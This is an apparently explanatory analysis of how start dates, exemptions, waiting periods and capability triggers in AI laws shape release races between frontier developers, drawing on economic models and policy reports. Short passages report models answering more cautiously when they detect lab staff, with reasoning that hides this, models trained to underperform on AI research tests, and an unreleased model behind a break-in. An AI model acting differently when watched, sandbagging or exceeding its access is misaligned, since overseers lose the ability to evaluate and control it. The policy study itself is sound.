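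The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act will then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. If the bill passed in June 2027 with its timetable unchanged, most of its measures would start in December 2028.

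## How a delayed start could affect a race between AI developers

The firm in the opening example chose between preparing, waiting and rushing without considering its rivals. AI developers watch one another closely, and they are already competing over release dates when they learn that a rule will take effect in a year. Laws on frontier AI are too new to show how a start date affects that competition. The evidence so far comes from economic models published since late 2025, and most of their numbers are illustrative rather than estimated.

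### Two developers, one market

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers who start work on the same day and choose when to release. After *t* years of development, a model has quality q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Buyers pay in proportion to quality, and developers discount later income at a rate *r*. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half because customers build on a product and dislike switching. Harm to the public is (1 − q)², so a more developed model does less harm, and neither developer pays for it.

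If γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a developer without a rival releases its model when further improvement is no longer worth the delay, at ln((γ + r)/r)/γ = ln 11, or about 2.40 years. The model then has a quality of 0.91 and a discounted value of 0.715.

With a rival and α = 0.6, the developer that releases second has no further reason to hurry, so it releases at 2.40 years and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. Releasing first earns more than that once 0.6 × e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) exceeds 0.286, at about 0.72 years. Neither developer can safely wait longer, because the other would release just before it. The leader's model has a quality of only 0.51 and does about 29 times as much harm as the lone developer's. Each developer earns 0.286, but would earn 0.358 if both waited until 2.40 years and split the market.

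Rivalry causes nearly all of this haste. With harm weighted as in Qi's example, the best release time for society is 2.64 years, only three months later than the lone developer's. More rivals increase the haste. If the first of three developers keeps 60 per cent and the other two share the rest, the leader releases at 0.28 years.

In Qi's example, one developer releases first and the other follows 20 months later, although Qi states that both release at the early date. If both released at 0.72 years, each would earn 0.238, so either would do better to wait and earn 0.286. Real releases look closer to Qi's statement, because xAI, Google and Anthropic released major models within a week of one another in November 2025, which Qi cites as support. The 20-month wait suggests that the example overstates the advantage of releasing first, or that real followers already have nearly finished models.

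Developers may also hurry because they distrust one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a developer deciding whether to be the first to launch artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. The smallest prize that justifies going first is (I − D(p₁ − p₂))/p₁, where *I* is the cost of launching, *D* is the damage from an unsafe system, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that its own system and its rival's are safe. With a cost of 10, damage of 100 and a 90 per cent chance that its own system is safe, a developer needs a prize of 11.1 if it thinks its rival's system is equally likely to be safe. If it puts the rival's chance at 85 per cent, a prize of 5.6 is enough. Several developers can be in this position at once, since each can believe that its own system is the safest.

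Competition between developers matters in any period when restraint is voluntary, including the time before a rule takes effect. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when safety measures fell behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would help nobody if rivals carried on.

### A waiting period for finished models

A regulator could make developers wait a fixed time between declaring a model finished and releasing it. Qi concludes that this would make released models less safe. With a three-month wait, Qi argues, the leading developer would declare its model finished at 0.47 years so that it could still release at 0.72. The regulator would freeze the model during the wait, so the public would get the 0.47-year version. Its quality would be 0.37 instead of 0.51, and the harm would rise from 0.24 to 0.39.

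Qi acknowledges that the result depends on the freeze. Drug approval involves a similar freeze, since a company cannot reformulate a drug while the regulator reviews it. China has required generative AI services to pass a filing and security assessment before release since August 2023, but Qi offers no data on whether the requirement has made those services worse.

Qi's payoffs do not support the conclusion even with the freeze. The wait multiplies the leader's income and the follower's by the same discount factor, which cancels out when a developer compares the two. Leading therefore becomes worthwhile at 0.72 years, as it does without the rule. The developer declares its model finished then and releases it three months later, at 0.97 years, with the same quality as without the rule. Without the freeze, a developer could declare at 0.47 years, keep improving the model and release it at 0.72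 years, so the wait would change nothing.

The usefulness of a postponement depends on what people do with it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives a new model to defenders first, such as the people who repair software, while attackers have only the previous generation. The benefit depends on how much more capable the new model is than the old one, and much less on its overall capability. A fixed wait for every release would therefore delay small updates for little gain and might be too short for a large jump in capability.

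### Adding a start date

Qi's model does not include start dates, but they are easy to add. Suppose a law takes effect *T* years after development begins. It permanently exempts AI models released before *T*, and complying with it reduces the value of later ones by 10 per cent.

A lone developer that ignores the date releases at 2.40 years and earns 0.9 × 0.715 = 0.644. If it releases just before the law starts at *T*, it earns e^(−0.1T)(1 − e^(−T)), which exceeds 0.644 once *T* passes about 1.33 years. The developer therefore rushes if *T* is between about 1.33 and 2.40 years. If the law starts sooner, a model released before it would be too poor to sell well, so the developer waits until 2.40 years and complies. If the law starts later, the developer has already released. The worst start date for the public is just after 1.33 years, when the developer releases 13 months early and the harm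 is 0.07 instead of 0.008.

With two developers, the exemption can make the leader release sooner even when neither rushes to meet the start date. If the start date *T* falls between 0.61 and 1.33 years, the leader is exempt and the follower must comply. This lowers the value of coming second from 0.286 to 0.258, so going first becomes worthwhile at 0.61 years instead of 0.72, about six weeks sooner. If both must comply, the compliance cost doesn't change when the leader releases.

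| Law starts at (years) | Lone developer | Leader of two | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0.61 | 2.40, complies | 0.72, complies | 2.40, complies |
| 0.61 to 1.33 | 2.40, complies | 0.61, exempt | 2.40, complies |
| 1.33 to 2.40 | just before the start, exempt | 0.61 to 0.72, exempt | just before the start, exempt |
| After 2.40 | 2.40, exempt | 0.72, exempt | 2.40, exempt |

Developers rush to release by the start date only if their product is nearly finished. At 1.33 years, the product already has about four fifths of the quality it would have at 2.40 years. If quality improved four times as fast, the range of start dates that cause a rush would shrink from thirteen months to less than six.

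The incentive to rush also depends on how long the exemption lasts. If the exemption ends after two years and income arrives evenly over time, the developer rushes only when *T* is between 1.86 and 2.40 years. If a new model that must comply replaces the exempt one after six months, that range shrinks to between 2.10 and 2.40 years.

Even then, the extension predicts that a developer within days of finishing would always release before the date, because a few more days' work would add almost nothing to quality. Anthropic and OpenAI launched AI systems three to five days after the EU's August 2025 cut-off, perhaps because moving a launch has drawbacks that this model omits.

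### Short and long windows

Suppose lone developers are spread evenly over the 2.40 years of development on the day a legislature adopts a law. The table shows what they would do under the rule above, with shares rounded.

| Time from adoption to start | Finish as planned, exempt | Rush, exempt | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 12 months | 42% | 45% | 14% |
| 18 months | 63% | 37% | 0% |

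A longer window mainly lets more developers finish at their own pace and stay exempt. It hardly changes how many rush. With 18 months' notice, no model in development on the day of adoption has to comply. Models that developers start later must comply, and frontier developers start new ones often, so the loss is smaller than the table suggests.

The case for a long window is that a safety test needs a standard and someone competent to apply it. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Jacob Steinhardt's research group, Transluce, found that models tend to answer more cautiously when they infer that the user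 works at an AI lab. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, and Steinhardt said the field does not know how to solve this.

Governments and companies also haven't agreed on who should do the testing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. METR, which ran the investigation, says it takes no money from frontier developers. An evaluator at the contractor Booz Allen also complained that many tests measure only performance, not how often a model writes insecure code.

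If a law required a passing test score starting next month, the tests would be of doubtful value and some of the parties would distrust the evaluators. But a delay alone does not produce evaluators. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline for the high-risk AI standards, and the AI Office was short of staff even after two years' notice.

One objection to a delayed start is that AI changes too much before the rules take effect. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei notes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

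*How to pace the US frontier* describes a scenario in which AI that fully automates software engineering, called the Automated Coder, leads to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything in 18 months if nobody slows down. Members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it, put the most likely arrival of the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. If it arrived in mid-2027 and Congress passed a bill that month with the 18-month timetable now before it, the rules would take effect around the time AI began to beat top experts at nearly everything.

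The scenario rests on judgment, and slower progress would weaken the argument. But the two positions concern different duties. Developers need very little time to give evaluators access to a model, even though evaluators need time to learn how to judge it.

### Models already on the market

If the rules also cover models already released, developers gain nothing by rushing to release before the start date. In the extension above, a developer that released just before *T* would pay the same 10 per cent as one that released later. America's tax on stocks of CFCs worked the same way.

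The drawback of applying the rules to models released before the start date is that developers would have to test and document models they may be about to retire, and they may no longer have the records. The law could give developers a few months after the start date to bring older models up to standard or withdraw them. Since developers replace frontier models so quickly, few would stay on sale long enough for this to be a heavy burden.

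Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall or repair the copies people have made. A model released this way just before the start date therefore gains an exemption that no later rule can fully remove. These releases have the most to gain from a long delay. A legislature that wants to cover them would have to start the pre-publication duties early, even if it allows more time for the others.

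### Release, training or internal use

Most duties in current laws apply when a developer releases a model, but a developer can use a model for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four frameworks on this point. A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban developers from deploying a model unless they comply, but it defines deployment as giving outsiders access. A developer could run a very capable model inside the company for years without triggering the ban. The bill would also make developers hand over code and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know which companies to ask.

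The California and New York laws cover developers' internal use of their models, and the quarterly summaries that large developers send regulators must address the catastrophic risks of that use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. They have to publish reports on new models only when outsiders get access.

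Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Kwon and Casper think it covers most models used internally, because it treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system for its own use. But the detailed report on each model is due only when a developer places it on the market.

A release-based rule gives a developer an alternative to rushing. It can keep its best model in-house past the start date, use it to build the next one, and comply only when it sells something. Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external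 deployment.

Tying duties to training would cover these models, but an exemption for models already in training would be easy to abuse. A developer could start a small training run the day before the law takes effect and do most of the training afterwards. Counting only the computing power used after the start date would close that loophole.

Exempting existing systems makes little sense for internal use. Developers may retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools, so after a few months it would be impossible to tell whether it was still the same system. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Those duties fit the risk, but enforcing them depends on what the company reports. A limit on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to check,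 though it tracks the danger less well.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists what regulators could ask for in the meantime: an internally deployed model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards, and who is in charge of it. Companies already have most of this information, so a reporting requirement would need little notice.

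The AI Futures Project proposes letting developers use a model for their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. Auditors would need to tell which uses count as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

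### Duties that start when a capability arrives

A legislature could have a duty take effect when AI reaches a certain ability instead of on a fixed date. This would avoid burdening developers before the danger exists, and they would have no set date to rush to beat. The AI Futures Project, for example, favours strict limits starting roughly when the Automated Coder arrives.

If a duty starts only once AI reaches a set milestone, it may start too late or never. The AI Futures Project warns that the government could change its mind, or that AI may have reached more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees this one has passed. Developers would also have a reason to make their AI look less capable than it is, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on such tasks to bring out its real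 ability, and by having AI systems check the company's research for signs of deception.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated how 80 firms respond to a clear legal line. The firms learned by trial and error which of seven strategies earned the most, and they copied successful competitors. The strategies ranged from doing more than the rules required to breaking them openly. Under vague rules, 36.7 per cent of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. Under clear, machine-readable rules, 41.1 per cent did, and an index of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

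Updating the clear rules as problems appeared cut harm slightly, to 0.194, but left the clustering almost unchanged. A design with randomised audits and checks on actual harm cut clustering to 38.0 per cent and harm to 0.177 with the same expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the checks on harm. Harm rose to 0.197 without them, but only to 0.179 without the randomisation.

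He's simulation uses synthetic firms and includes no start dates. Its result also depends on several assumptions together, since more precise enforcement alone raised clustering to only 37.6 per cent. But real firms have also stayed below thresholds. One European manufacturer, for example, kept two chemicals below 100 tonnes a year to postpone registration. A capability threshold for AI would probably lead to models that score just below it. Incidents could serve as a second trigger, so that a developer whose model broke out of a test would face the duty whatever the model's scores.

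### Reports first, limits later

California and New York began by requiring reports, which developers can write quickly, and left hard limits for later or for Congress. Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a similar order in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Reporting rules help build that ability when officials learn from the reports.

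Reporting can also become a routine that changes little. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews empirical studies, many of which found that firms changed their behaviour in anticipation of regulation. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms adopt the required documents and committees while their practices stay the same.

Reports and audits also do not change the race itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the risk its speed adds. Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that racing developers get through the dangerous period in 18 months. In the model, a common rule on research spending, chosen for their joint benefit, would stretch that to 69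 months.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that the Accord does not slow the race, because audits leave each developer with as much to gain from speed as before. Safety work alone helps less than slowing down. In the high-risk scenario, making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the common rule. Slowing down just one developer achieves much less than a rule for all.

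Gan's model assumes that more capable AI is more dangerous until safety research catches up, which suits the risk of losing control over AI. Qi's model assumes that development time alone makes an AI system safer, which suits ordinary defects. In both models, a binding rule for everyone works better than voluntary restraint. In Qi's, a minimum quality standard of 0.93 makes both developers release at the best date for society. But if the standard starts after the leader's release at about 0.72 years and exempts systems already released, it never binds the leader.

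Limits that come late are also harder to meet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without protection, the last model of the dangerous period would be about 57 times riskier than the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. At its usual rate, a developer achieves a little over two halvings in 18 months. If the cap started only after those 18 months, the developer would have to use all its computing power for safety research for more than ten months to catch up. A late pause also cannot undo the risks that the developer has already taken. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that a regulator must choose the cap anyway.

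If the danger were close, the AI Futures Project would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, because the government could order this crude limit with almost no preparation. It would then require developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to published safety research, with the safety share starting at perhaps 5 per cent and rising to 25. A cap on risk would come last, since it needs skilled assessors. The group wants the government and companies to try out all of these measures early, so that working versions are ready when needed.

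This order helps because each step needs only skills that exist when it starts. But it is much harder for politicians, who would have to stop the leading companies' research before they had a more precise tool. Early reporting and a trial of the low safety share seem more likely to pass, and both would train the evaluators needed for the later steps.

### Fixed dates

European legislators replaced the Commission's conditional start for the high-risk AI rules with a fixed date because firms can plan for one. Officials can also plan their hiring around a fixed date, and a firm cannot argue that it has yet to arrive. But legislators have to guess how capable AI will be on that day.

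Lawmakers could combine a fixed date with a trigger, so that a duty starts on, say, 1 January 2028 or when an independent test finds that a model has a listed ability, whichever comes first. A developer that hid its model's abilities could then delay the duty only until the fixed date. Outside evaluators would have to be at work from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the trigger had been met.

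Credits for early compliance, like those for cleaner truck engines, would give developers a reason to act before the rules take effect. These credits should not excuse later failures on the most dangerous risks, because one developer's extra care does not make up for another's accident.

A fixed start date suits a duty to test or report, but it suits a pause badly, because companies that knew when the pause would begin could run their models at full capacity beforehand to produce training data for later use. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the main weaknesses of a pause. Refrigerant importers stockpiled in the same way. A government that ordered a pause without notice would leave developers no time to stockpile data.
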